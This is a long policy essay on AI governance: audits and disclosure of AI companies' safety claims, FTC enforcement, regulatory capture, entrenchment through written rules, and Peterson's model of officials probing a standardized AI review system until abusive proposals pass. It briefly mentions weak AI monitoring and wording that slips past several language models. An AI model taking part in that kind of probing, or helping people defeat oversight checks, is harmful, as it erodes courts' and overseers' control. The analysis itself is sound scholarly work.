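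Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. They want auditors to have deep access on standard terms, so that companies can't pick a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to send full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Several of the coauthors work for METR or similar organizations, which could gain business from this. Still, regulators who receive unredacted reports may have the power to act on them.

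Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims only partly address this, since reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

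### When a promise becomes enforceable

METR can't penalize a company for a false claim, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sometimes can. American law forbids deceptive business practices, even when the company hasn't signed a contract. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices.

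Suppose the invented laboratory advertises that no model reaches customers without its chief scientist's written consent, then releases one without it. The advertisement serves as the written rule, and the FTC can demand the release records and bring a case itself. Such cases often end in a settlement order requiring the company to change its practices, with penalties for violations. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

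The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's report. Marketing materials help investigators in a deception case, who have to compare what a company told its customers with what it did.

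Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its stock offering to investors. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. With a subpoena, the FTC can get documents that METR sees only with Anthropic's permission, though a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

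Deception law leaves large gaps. Consumers can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the federal statute, so federal enforcement depends largely on the agency's priorities. Many state laws do allow private suits. A promise about a model that only the company's staff use may not affect any customer's choice. A company can usually avoid a deception charge by announcing a new policy before it stops following the old one, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

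### Promises that companies stop making

A company can also protect itself by promising less. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert the law firm WilmerHale published after Democrats won both houses of Congress, advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at companies' safety practices, such as how they test models before release.

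Some of this caution is healthy, because the public loses little when a company drops a promise it never meant to keep. But enforcement can also deter a company from making a promise it probably would have kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety pledge would earn a company $10 million in goodwill, that the company is 90 percent sure it can keep the pledge, and that breaking it would cost $200 million. The expected penalty of $20 million exceeds the value of the goodwill, so the company says nothing. It could make a vaguer pledge at less risk, but that would be nearly useless to everybody else. State disclosure laws limit this effect by requiring companies to make some statements.

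There is little evidence yet of how often this happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who lists version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy among Anthropic's retreats. Calvin also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding rules on the internal use of models. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Fear of enforcement may have played a part, but Anthropic adopted version 3.0 months before the FTC began its investigation, and competition explains that change at least as well.

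### Readers who cannot act

People can't act on what they learn from disclosure without standing or a remedy. Suppose published records reveal 80 percent of a company's breaches, someone has standing to complain about 10 percent of those, and half of the complaints lead to a penalty. The company is then penalized for 4 percent of its breaches. Perfect records would raise this only to 5 percent, while giving people standing to complain about half of the revealed breaches would raise it to 20 percent.

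A hospital administrator who reads METR's October review learns that Anthropic's monitoring may be weaker than it looked. If her hospital uses Claude, she can cancel the contract. If it doesn't, but she worries about an attack by somebody else's copy of Claude, the review gives her no way to make Anthropic improve.

Information can still help people without formal power if it reaches someone who has that power. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an index that scores technology companies on their respect for users' rights. The index gave campaigners newsworthy material. The people who protested against the sale of .org had no vote on it, but California's attorney general took their side. METR's readers would need a similar ally, such as an FTC lawyer who discovers that Anthropic told its customers something METR's reviewers had found to be wrong.

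## How written rules can entrench those who already hold power

The people best placed to write rules for AI are often those the rules should restrain. These insiders can benefit from written rules in four ways. They can draft rules that suit them, gain a formal right to a position they already hold in practice, comply on paper without changing what they do, or make the rules hard for others to amend. Most of the good evidence on all four comes from outside AI.

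### Drafting advantage

Officials who want to regulate a new technology usually know less about it than the companies that build it, so they ask the companies what is feasible. Requirements that would cost the companies a lot tend to sound impractical in their answers. Even if nobody takes a bribe or lies, the officials then write a rule close to what the largest companies already do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this case about AI, arguing that policymakers who know they lack expertise get it from dominant technology companies with interests of their own.

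The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in a 1971 article. He argued that an industry wants things only the state can provide, such as barriers against new competitors, and usually gets them because each company has far more at stake than any single customer or taxpayer. In one test, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. Readers came to identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

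His claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and that it operates mainly for their benefit, went well beyond his evidence. An essay in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among five weaknesses of the article. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the change and worked for it. An industry's approval of a rule doesn't prove capture, since a good rule can please an industry too. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, add that capture varies in degree, so a partly captured rule may still be better than none.

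The June 2026 executive order shows how hard this test is to pass. David Sacks reportedly succeeded in shortening the testing period, which is decent evidence that people close to the industry acted on purpose and got some of what they wanted. Calling it capture would also require showing that the public needed the original 90 days, which even some of the order's defenders disliked.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals. The interviews help identify methods to study, but 17 people's impressions can't show how often those methods work.

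In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then extracted the sources that each comment cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Businesses should have supplied more if they were winning by flooding officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

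This finding covers only public comments, not private contact such as the phone calls Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg made to the president in May. Counting citations also doesn't show whose comments changed a rule, and Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Yackee and others in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

Companies also pay for private access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Far more money goes to elections, with over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors going to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s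 Influence Operation* (2026).

Much of the election money is spent opposing rules, contrary to what Stigler would lead one to expect. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes how groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spend money to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who promote them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep competitors out, and that many other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, could try to sway an AI regulator against the technology.

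That is probably the best reply to the drafting argument, and it also bears on critics' charge of capture against Dario Amodei's plan for AI legislation. But POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. It is also possible to oppose a rule and still shape it, as Sacks did with the executive order.

Even a rule that no one has manipulated can favor large companies. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, to use invented numbers, the audit would cost 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives real examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large drug companies can handle the government's testing requirements far better than small innovators, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks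 to exit.

Neither example measures the cost of AI rules, and the number of small American banks had been falling for decades before 2010. Lawmakers can also adjust requirements to a company's size. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Turning a fact into a right

An airline that uses a slot at a crowded European airport for at least 80 percent of a season can normally keep it for the same season the next year. An airline that happened to be leaving at 8 a.m. therefore gains a claim to that slot without anyone having to decide that it deserves one. A new airline has to overcome that claim, even if passengers would prefer the newcomer.

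Informal authority can become entrenched in the same way. At first, one person makes the decisions only because others are in the habit of deferring to them. Then someone drafts a document about how the organization works and, wanting it to be accurate, records who decides. After that, the incumbent can cite the document, and any challenger has to argue for changing it.

In 2019 the developers of PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build AI models, added a governance document that named the project's maintainers, core developers and moderators and set out their responsibilities. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, think the document recorded a structure that already existed, because it described the arrangement in the present tense. They traced 265 substantive rule changes in PyTorch and two similar projects, TensorFlow and Paddle. Rules about who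 held which role tended to appear later and change less often than rules about daily work, such as how to submit code.

One would expect this pattern if written roles are hard to dislodge, but also if everyone was content with them, and the counts can't be used to tell which is true. Qiu and colleagues left out edits that only updated particular details, so replacing one maintainer's name with another's would probably not have counted as a change.

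Verisign's near-automatic right to renew its .com contract is a more complete example, because it grew out of an agreement that was due to expire. AI legislation could easily create something similar. Suppose Congress set up a standards board and gave a seat to each of the six companies that signed the September accord. If a seventh company overtook them all in 2028, it would need an act of Congress to get a seat, and the six could lobby against it.

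A written claim to power still depends on whether people honor it. The Internet Architecture Board lost its final say over standards within months of getting a written charter in 1992. The charter may have helped the board's opponents by showing who held the seats. Drafters can also set an end date for the arrangement they record, so that the incumbent has to win the position again.

### Compliance for show

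The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what American employers did after Congress banned job discrimination in 1964. The law was vague about how to comply, so employers created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and, later, antiharassment policies. Managers and lawyers came to see these as signs that an employer was obeying the law. Judges first mentioned the procedures and policies in opinions, then treated them as relevant. Eventually judges inferred from them that an employer had not discriminated, which meant that employers had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them.

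In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this account on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the period. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

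*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analyzed the same set of opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of such procedures without examining them.

Some of that deference may have been deserved, because employers who set up good procedures may also discriminate less. Published opinions are also an unusual sample of disputes, since many cases settle. But a judge who never asks how a grievance procedure works can't tell whether an employer treats workers fairly or only has good paperwork.

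Auditors can make much the same mistake. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organization's internal controls and spend less effort checking its actual work. Organizations then put effort into producing records that are easy to audit. His argument is better treated as a warning about what to check, because he was interpreting a broad social trend and didn't measure how much worse audited organizations performed.

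The September accord could easily allow this. An auditor could confirm that a company's safety team met every week and signed every form, yet never test whether a model helps people make pathogens. If a court later accepted the signed forms as proof of reasonable care, the company would have a defense that it lacked before the accord.

However, nobody can audit a frontier developer without relying partly on its systems, because no auditor could read every conversation with a model or watch every training run. The developer's paperwork can also help a skeptical reviewer, as Anthropic's written claims about risk helped METR. Similarly, an employee whose complaint led to no action can use the records of a grievance procedure to argue that the procedure is a sham, if the judge is willing to examine them.

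### Lock-in

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call entrenchment formal when it works through the legal rules that govern political change. The people who first write a charter usually write its amendment rule too, and they can set the threshold just above the number of votes their opponents are likely to get.

Suppose the invented laboratory has seven directors and its founders choose three of them. If four votes can amend the bylaws, the other four directors can change anything the founders wrote. If the founders have written in a two-thirds requirement, an amendment needs five votes, so their three directors can veto any change without the founders gaining a seat. The founders can protect this veto by requiring a two-thirds vote to change the amendment rule as well.

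There is little evidence on how much first drafts matter. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, compared the first and latest governance documents of open-source projects, using versions up to 2022. The average number of kinds of role the documents covered rose slightly, from 3.46 to 3.95, but the share of rules about project leaders didn't change significantly. Noori and colleagues conclude that projects neither consolidate nor dismantle formal leadership, and that choices in the first document tend to persist.

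The data do not fully support the second conclusion. Of the 637 projects with two versions to compare, only 279 had versions from different days. A companion paper, *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that many documents hardly changed while a few changed a great deal. Neither paper measures how hard the documents were to amend, so the stability could be because the threshold for amendment was high or because people had little interest in changing anything.

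Levinson and Sachs's main argument is that politicians can entrench themselves just as well without amendment rules, which is the strongest reply to people who blame lock-in on those rules. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican-dominated legislature sharply curtailed collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. This weakened the party's opponents without changing any election rule. Social Security has no special legal protection against repeal, but Franklin Roosevelt designed it to create a large group of people who would defend it.

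AI companies can entrench themselves in this way too. If staff in hundreds of government offices built their work around a company's models, the company would be hard to replace even if officials could cancel its contract at a month's notice. Donations that help elect friendly lawmakers may protect a company better than any bylaw. Abolishing supermajority rules would leave both advantages in place.

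It would also remove some useful protections. Levinson and Sachs note that people generally accept and even celebrate constitutional entrenchment, partly because it protects rights. The two-thirds rule that protects the founders could also stop a later board from abolishing the laboratory's safety committee.

### Hardening rules on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a public record of nearly every edit, so researchers can track how its rules became more rigid. In 2005, its editors introduced a structured process for proposing policies. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that 27 of 217 proposals (12 percent) succeeded that year, compared with 24 of 348 (7 percent) in 2006. Successes barely changed, but failures rose from 190 to 324. The acceptance rate then stayed low, and by 2011 editors were making only 16 proposals a year.

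Existing policies also became harder to change. Editors increasingly reverted changes to policies and guidelines, and they were more likely to revert newer editors' changes than veterans'. Newcomers could still get their views into writing, but mostly in essays, which stayed much more open and offer advice that nobody has to follow. Editors wrote 69 essays in 2005 and at least 185 a year after 2006. Of the new essays in 2006, 22 percent had started as failed policy proposals.

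Over the same period, Wikipedia got much worse at keeping newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues had volunteers judge new editors' first contributions to exclude vandals. Among the newcomers who were trying to help, 25.6 percent of those who joined in the first half of 2006 were still editing two months or more later, compared with 11.7 percent of those who joined a year afterward.

Halfaker and colleagues tie the loss mainly to veterans reverting newcomers' edits, particularly with software built for speed. When a newcomer tried to discuss a revert, editors who had made it by hand replied more than half the time, while those who had used a tool called Huggle replied 7 percent of the time. The researchers did not test whether the hardened policies themselves drove anybody away.

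Another, fairly innocent explanation for the hardening is that Wikipedia had policies on most of the obvious subjects by 2006, so later proposals may have been less useful. That doesn't fully explain why newer editors did worse than veterans, although veterans presumably also knew better what others would accept. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later repeated several of the tests on hundreds of smaller wikis and reproduced the results they could check. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published an argument that similar patterns in such different projects probably come from forces inside the communities.

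### Insiders without many rules

Early leaders can hold on to power without much written procedure. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested the sociologist Robert Michels's early twentieth-century idea that a small group of early members comes to monopolize power as an organization grows. They analyzed the complete editing records of 683 large wikis hosted by Wikia, from 2004 to April 2010.

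Shaw and Hill found that when the number of contributors to a wiki grew roughly 2.7-fold, the odds that it would add a new administrator fell by 19 percent. Even after they adjusted for overall activity, administrators in larger wikis also did more of the administrative work and reverted more edits by experienced contributors. Some of these reverts were surely good editing. The findings are averages, and some wikis looked more democratic than others.

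Many of the wikis had little formal bureaucracy and no clearly defined roles, but this lack of detailed rules had not kept them open to new leaders. They weren't purely informal, though, since administrators held official positions.

The realistic alternative to written rules may be a group whose insiders nobody chose, as Freeman argued, but critics of codification often compare written rules with an open group in which anyone can rise. It is more useful to ask whether codification makes insiders easier to displace. Displacing an informal insider means persuading enough people to stop deferring at about the same time, while displacing a formal one means winning a vote, a lawsuit or a contract negotiation, and either may be harder.

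| Insider | Displacement before codification | Displacement afterward | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company running .com | The government could let its agreement expire in 1998 | ICANN must renew unless there is a serious, unfixed breach | Higher |
| Leaders of the internet's standards bodies in 1992 | Participants had no regular way to replace them | A randomly drawn committee reviews about half the seats each year | Lower, though the rules favor incumbents |
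| Whoever ran the internet's root | Server operators could stop following Jon Postel, but had no procedure for replacing him | ICANN's Empowered Community can remove directors | Lower on paper, but untested |
| The invented laboratory's chief scientist | Colleagues could stop deferring | The board must amend the bylaw, or somebody must dismiss the scientist | Higher for colleagues, possibly lower for shareholders |

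The first two cases differ partly in who had bargaining power when the rules were written. ICANN needed the incumbent's cooperation to get started, while many of the engineers who revolted in 1992 had no seat on either board and wanted a way to replace the leaders.

Two written rules on the same subject can also differ in whether they entrench those who already hold power. A security firm that officials have left off the list of trusted partners for new AI models can't easily argue that it deserves a place, because it doesn't know their criteria. Publishing the criteria would make it easier for the firm to displace a less suitable partner, while writing the current partners' names into a statute would make it harder.

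## When a predictable approval process helps the next person in charge

Clear approval criteria help an excluded firm argue for inclusion, but they can also help a new government work out which abuses it can get approved. In Peterson's April 2026 mathematical model of this problem, well-meaning officials use AI to make government decisions faster and more consistent, and set up a standardized review process to keep those decisions lawful. A successor who wants to weaken the courts and other checks then inherits the process.

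### Learning what passes

Peterson divides possible government actions into those that are clearly allowed, those that are clearly forbidden, and a gray area in between. Even in the gray area, a review process has to either pass an action or flag it, and a flag delays or blocks the action. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". The term refers only to what an office's review lets through, not to AI alignment in the usual sense.

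Suppose a tax agency uses a language model to score proposed audits of charities from 0 to 1 for how well they comply with the law. Proposals above 0.8 go ahead, those below 0.4 are flagged, and a person decides the rest. A new minister wants to go after charities that criticize the government. Her staff propose auditing charities that campaign on political issues, and the proposal is flagged. They try charities with foreign donors, then only those that also filed a late tax return. The third version passes, and it covers most of the critics. If the labor inspectorate uses the same review system, the staff can try the same wording there.

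In an older agency, the minister would have had to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give matching reasons. Any of them could have refused or called a journalist. Peterson argues that AI review removes much of this friction. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared the same would happen inside companies and armies.

Checklists and older software can also create a boundary that people can learn. Peterson singles out generative AI because it can handle many kinds of work but gives uncertain answers that are hard to defend in court. Agencies therefore add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records to its use, which make the boundary more stable.

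### The formula

Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through AI review. Codification, s, measures how standardized and repeatable the review is, from 0 to 1. Safeguards, r, are the institutions that limit misuse of the process, and Peterson treats them as already in place when officials adopt AI.

As an agency uses AI review for more of its cases, it has to codify more of its decisions, because human reviewers have limited time. Suppose they can handle 5 percent of all the agency's cases. If the agency sends a tenth of its cases through AI review, it can pass half of those to a person. If it sends all of them, it can pass on only 5 percent, so it has to narrow the band between 0.4 and 0.8.

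Peterson defines failure as a state in which courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or undo what the executive does, even if elections continue. A successor can cause it by openly breaking the rules, which succeeds with probability F0, or by finding gray-area actions that pass review and last long enough to do serious damage.

The second route depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 5 percent after 50 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. In the simplified version that Peterson uses for most results, this chance is 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)), where μ0 is the baseline risk of abuse within the rules, which exists even without standardized AI review, xs is the product of scale and codification, and η is how strongly that product adds to the risk. The formula multiplies scale and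 codification because scale gives the successor more places to try, while codification makes a lesson from one place more useful in the next. Better safeguards reduce both μ0 and η.

The checks survive only if both routes fail, so the probability of failure is

F = 1 − (1 − F0) exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

F is the risk once an autocrat is in office. If there were a 10 percent chance of such a successor, an F of 0.4 would mean an overall risk of 4 percent.

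### Why more codification can backfire

Codification lowers F0, because fixed criteria and good records make open violations easier to spot and reverse. It also raises the second term, because the review responds more predictably to each attempt. To see which effect is larger, hold scale and safeguards fixed and differentiate F with respect to s. Writing F0′ for the slope of F0, which is zero or negative, this gives

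dF/ds = exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)) × [F0′ + (1 − F0)ηx]

The exponential is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. More codification raises the risk when

(1 − F0)ηx > −F0′

The right side is the open abuse that a little more codification would still prevent. The left side is the abuse within the rules that the same increase would add, counting only cases where open abuse would have failed anyway. Peterson assumes that the right side shrinks as codification increases, because the first rules and records stop the most blatant violations and later ones add mostly paperwork. Under that assumption, F can switch from falling to rising at most once.

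As an illustration with invented numbers, let F0 = 0.5(1 − s)², μ0 = 0 and ηx = 0.5.

| Codification, s | Chance that open abuse succeeds, F0 | Chance that abuse within the rules succeeds | Total risk, F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

At s = 0.2, the right side of the condition is 0.80 and the left side is 0.34, so more codification still helps. The two sides are equal at about s = 0.55, and above that value more codification hurts.

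If ηx is only 0.1, because the agency uses AI review sparingly or has strong safeguards, the turning point moves to about s = 0.90. Total risk has fallen to 0.09 by then, and full codification raises it by less than half a percentage point. Even in the first case, the risk is 0.39 with full codification, compared with 0.50 with none. The example is therefore a reason to avoid the last rounds of standardization, but not to go back to unwritten practice.

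### Auditability and standardization

The variable s combines auditability and standardization, which reforms usually increase together. Auditability is how well overseers can trace and challenge decisions. Standardization, in this narrower sense, is how stable and reusable the boundary is for insiders who see the results of review. When Peterson separates them, more auditability always lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged, while more standardization raises it wherever AI review is in use. In the first example, raising auditability to 1 while holding standardization at 0.3 would give a risk of 0.14, compared with 0.39 if both were 1.

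These results follow almost directly from the setup, since Peterson lets auditability affect only open abuse and standardization affect only abuse within the rules. In an actual office, the two effects would be harder to separate. If the tax agency's system gives a written reason for rejecting the minister's first proposal, a judge can use it as evidence, but it also helps the minister's staff write the second. The agency could send the reasons only to an independent inspector, but the staff would still learn something from each rejection. Auditability could also help against abuse within the rules, because a judge who saw the first two proposals could much more easily conclude that late tax returns were a pretext.

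Hiding the criteria from the public would probably make things worse, because insiders can learn what gets approved by using the process and outsiders can't. The administration's unpublished August framework for AI releases has a similar weakness.

### Safeguards that arrive late

Peterson describes three kinds of safeguard. One limits how many versions of an action political leaders can put through review. Another separates the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, so that leaders can't easily turn its feedback into a plan. The third provides a fast way to challenge and reverse harmful actions that pass review. At the tax agency, these could be a cap on resubmissions, an independent review office, and a court that can stop an audit within days.

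None of these safeguards can be perfect, because courts need time to hear evidence and honest officials need a review that reliably tells them what the law will allow. Safeguards also tend to be slow to set up, since they require legislation and independent staff, while the savings from AI come quickly. A government may therefore expand AI review before the protections are ready, even if it expects a dangerous successor.

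A budget crisis could push a government into such an expansion, which might outlast the crisis. The next democratic government would inherit a system that thousands of routine decisions depend on. It would want to keep the audit records and make the boundary less reusable, perhaps by giving agencies separate review systems. But each further step disrupts services and costs money, especially in a larger system, and the benefit shrinks as the risk falls. Peterson shows that such a government can rationally stop before the risk is back below the level it considers acceptable.

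### Autocratic legalism in Hungary

Governments were using lawful procedures to remove checks on themselves long before generative AI. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes leaders who win elections and then use legal and constitutional change to dismantle the limits on their power. The political scientist Javier Corrales had already used the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, where the government made new laws, reinterpreted old ones and left inconvenient ones unenforced. Scheppele emphasizes new laws more than Corrales does.

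Scheppele's main example is Hungary, where in 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote, enough to amend the constitution alone. In 2011 parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The stated aims were a uniform retirement age across the public service and a better balance of ages in the courts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012). Judges who had already reached 62 had to leave by June 30, 2012, Courthouse News' *Judges Trump Hungary's Age Limits in High Court* reported. EUbusiness' *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges* put the number removed at about 200, a tenth of the total.

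The lower retirement age applied to all judges, but it affected court leaders most. Judges rose to leadership positions through long careers, so removing the oldest ones opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Because careers were predictable, the government would have been able to tell in advance which jobs the change would free.

Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in July, according to the Hungarian Government's *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory*. The EU's court ruled in November that it was unjustified age discrimination, in an expedited case that took less than five months, according to European Sources Online. Both rulings came after the June deadline. Peterson's model fits this problem well, because a remedy in the model works mainly by shortening the time a harmful action stays in force.

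The case fits less well in other respects, because Orbán changed the rules, while the successor in Peterson's argument leaves them alone and looks for abuses they allow. A government that can amend the constitution has little need to submit draft after draft to a review system, so Peterson's mechanism would matter more to a leader without the votes to change the law. Hungary is good evidence that lawful procedure can weaken courts, but it doesn't show whether standardized review makes that easier.

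The retirement age remained a political tool. In 2013 the Fidesz government lifted it so that five of its preferred Constitutional Court judges could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party won more than two-thirds of the seats. In July the new majority amended the constitution to set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15 on September 1. The amendment also removed the country's president.

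Human Rights Watch had objected in June that the plan lacked due process safeguards. Verfassungsblog (2026) published a defense of it as an exceptional and temporary step, partly because the president no longer seemed impartial. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that some removals could be justified but think age was the wrong test. They would have ended the term of every Constitutional Court judge whom one party had elected without meaningful opposition involvement. I agree, because that test would have addressed the actual complaint about the judges.

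Magyar's government also has to work through institutions that Orbán's party staffed over 16 years. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) summarizes research on democracies that suffered autocratic capture and then recovered in the past thirty years. Ninety percent of them had another autocratic episode within five years. Inherited procedures may explain some of these relapses, but so might polarization or a weak economy.

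### How much depends on the assumptions

Peterson has no data on whether AI review has this effect, but researchers could test the model's predictions. After a change of government, actions that pass review but provoke public dispute should be more common in agencies with broad, standardized AI review, especially where officials get quick feedback on their drafts. The model also predicts that governments will reverse emergency expansions only partly. Comparing agencies fairly would be difficult because those that adopt AI widely probably differ from others in many ways.

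The turning point is sensitive to the curves one assumes. The table changes one assumption at a time in the first example.

| Change to the example | Codification at which total risk starts to rise |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.55 |
| The successor pursues only the more promising route | 0.40 |
| Codification also cuts the baseline risk μ0 steadily, from 0.3 to 0 | 0.80 |
| F0 falls in a straight line, from 0.5 to 0 | Never |
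| Codification steadily settles gray-area cases until none are left to exploit | Never |

Peterson accepts that the reversal could disappear if codification shrank the gray area fast enough, but argues that procedures can't settle disputes over constitutional values. That seems right for questions like how far a president's emergency powers extend, though a clear statute could settle many questions about which charities a tax agency may audit.

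Other omissions make the model too optimistic. The formula treats each decision point as a separate chance of failure, but agencies may share software and training data. Peterson cites research on attacks that work against several language models at once. This suggests that wording that gets past one agency's system might also get past another's.

The baseline risk, μ0, is a more serious problem. In Peterson's formula it depends only on safeguards, so codification can't reduce the gray-area abuse that officials already commit when they have wide discretion, even though reducing that abuse is one of the main reasons to write rules. Peterson acknowledges that when officials have discretion, a leader may find a pliable one as easily as a whistleblower. But the formula leaves out the possibility that codification takes power away from the pliable official.

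*Autocratic Legalism* describes how opponents of the new autocrats lose their jobs, are refused benefits on technical grounds, or are evicted over minor violations. Much of this depends on officials' freedom to choose whom to pursue.

Discretion also worked badly in choosing the head of Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria. The president used to have wide discretion over whom to nominate. According to Fazekas and colleagues, the current head got the job with no meaningful experience as a judge, through tailor-made legislation and against the clear opposition of the judiciary. Under the 2026 amendment, the president must choose from at most three candidates recommended by the judiciary. A future president who wants a loyal chief judge will know exactly what the procedure allows, but can nominate only someone the judiciary has recommended.

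## Proposals to write the rules down, compared by who can change and contest them

Anyone who writes a rule for AI now is also writing it for future officials and executives. In the United States, the states have gone furthest. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has a Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply with its AI Act. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Congress had passed no new AI safety law. Federal proposals include a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and an outline of stricter legislation that Dario Amodei published on November 30.

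| | Who drafted it | What it makes public | Who can block a release | Who can appeal | Who can amend it | Does it expire? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | State senator Scott Wiener, drawing on an expert report | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | Nobody | Developers facing penalties, and whistleblowers facing retaliation | State legislature | No |
| RAISE Act | Two state legislators, then the governor's office | Much the same | Nobody | Developers facing penalties | State legislature | No |
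| EU Code | Independent experts, with about 1,000 participants | Summaries of safety documents, in some cases | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Developers, in EU courts | The Commission's AI Office organizes revisions | Formal EU standards can replace it |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits, final emergency orders | The commerce secretary | The developer, first to the secretary and later in court | Congress, though officials can raise the coverage thresholds | Emergency orders do, but the act doesn't |
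| Amodei's outline | Anthropic's chief executive | Serious incidents, with sensitive details kept for evaluators and regulators | The government | Left to a "well-defined administrative process" | Congress, with states free to go further in most areas | Left to the eventual bill |

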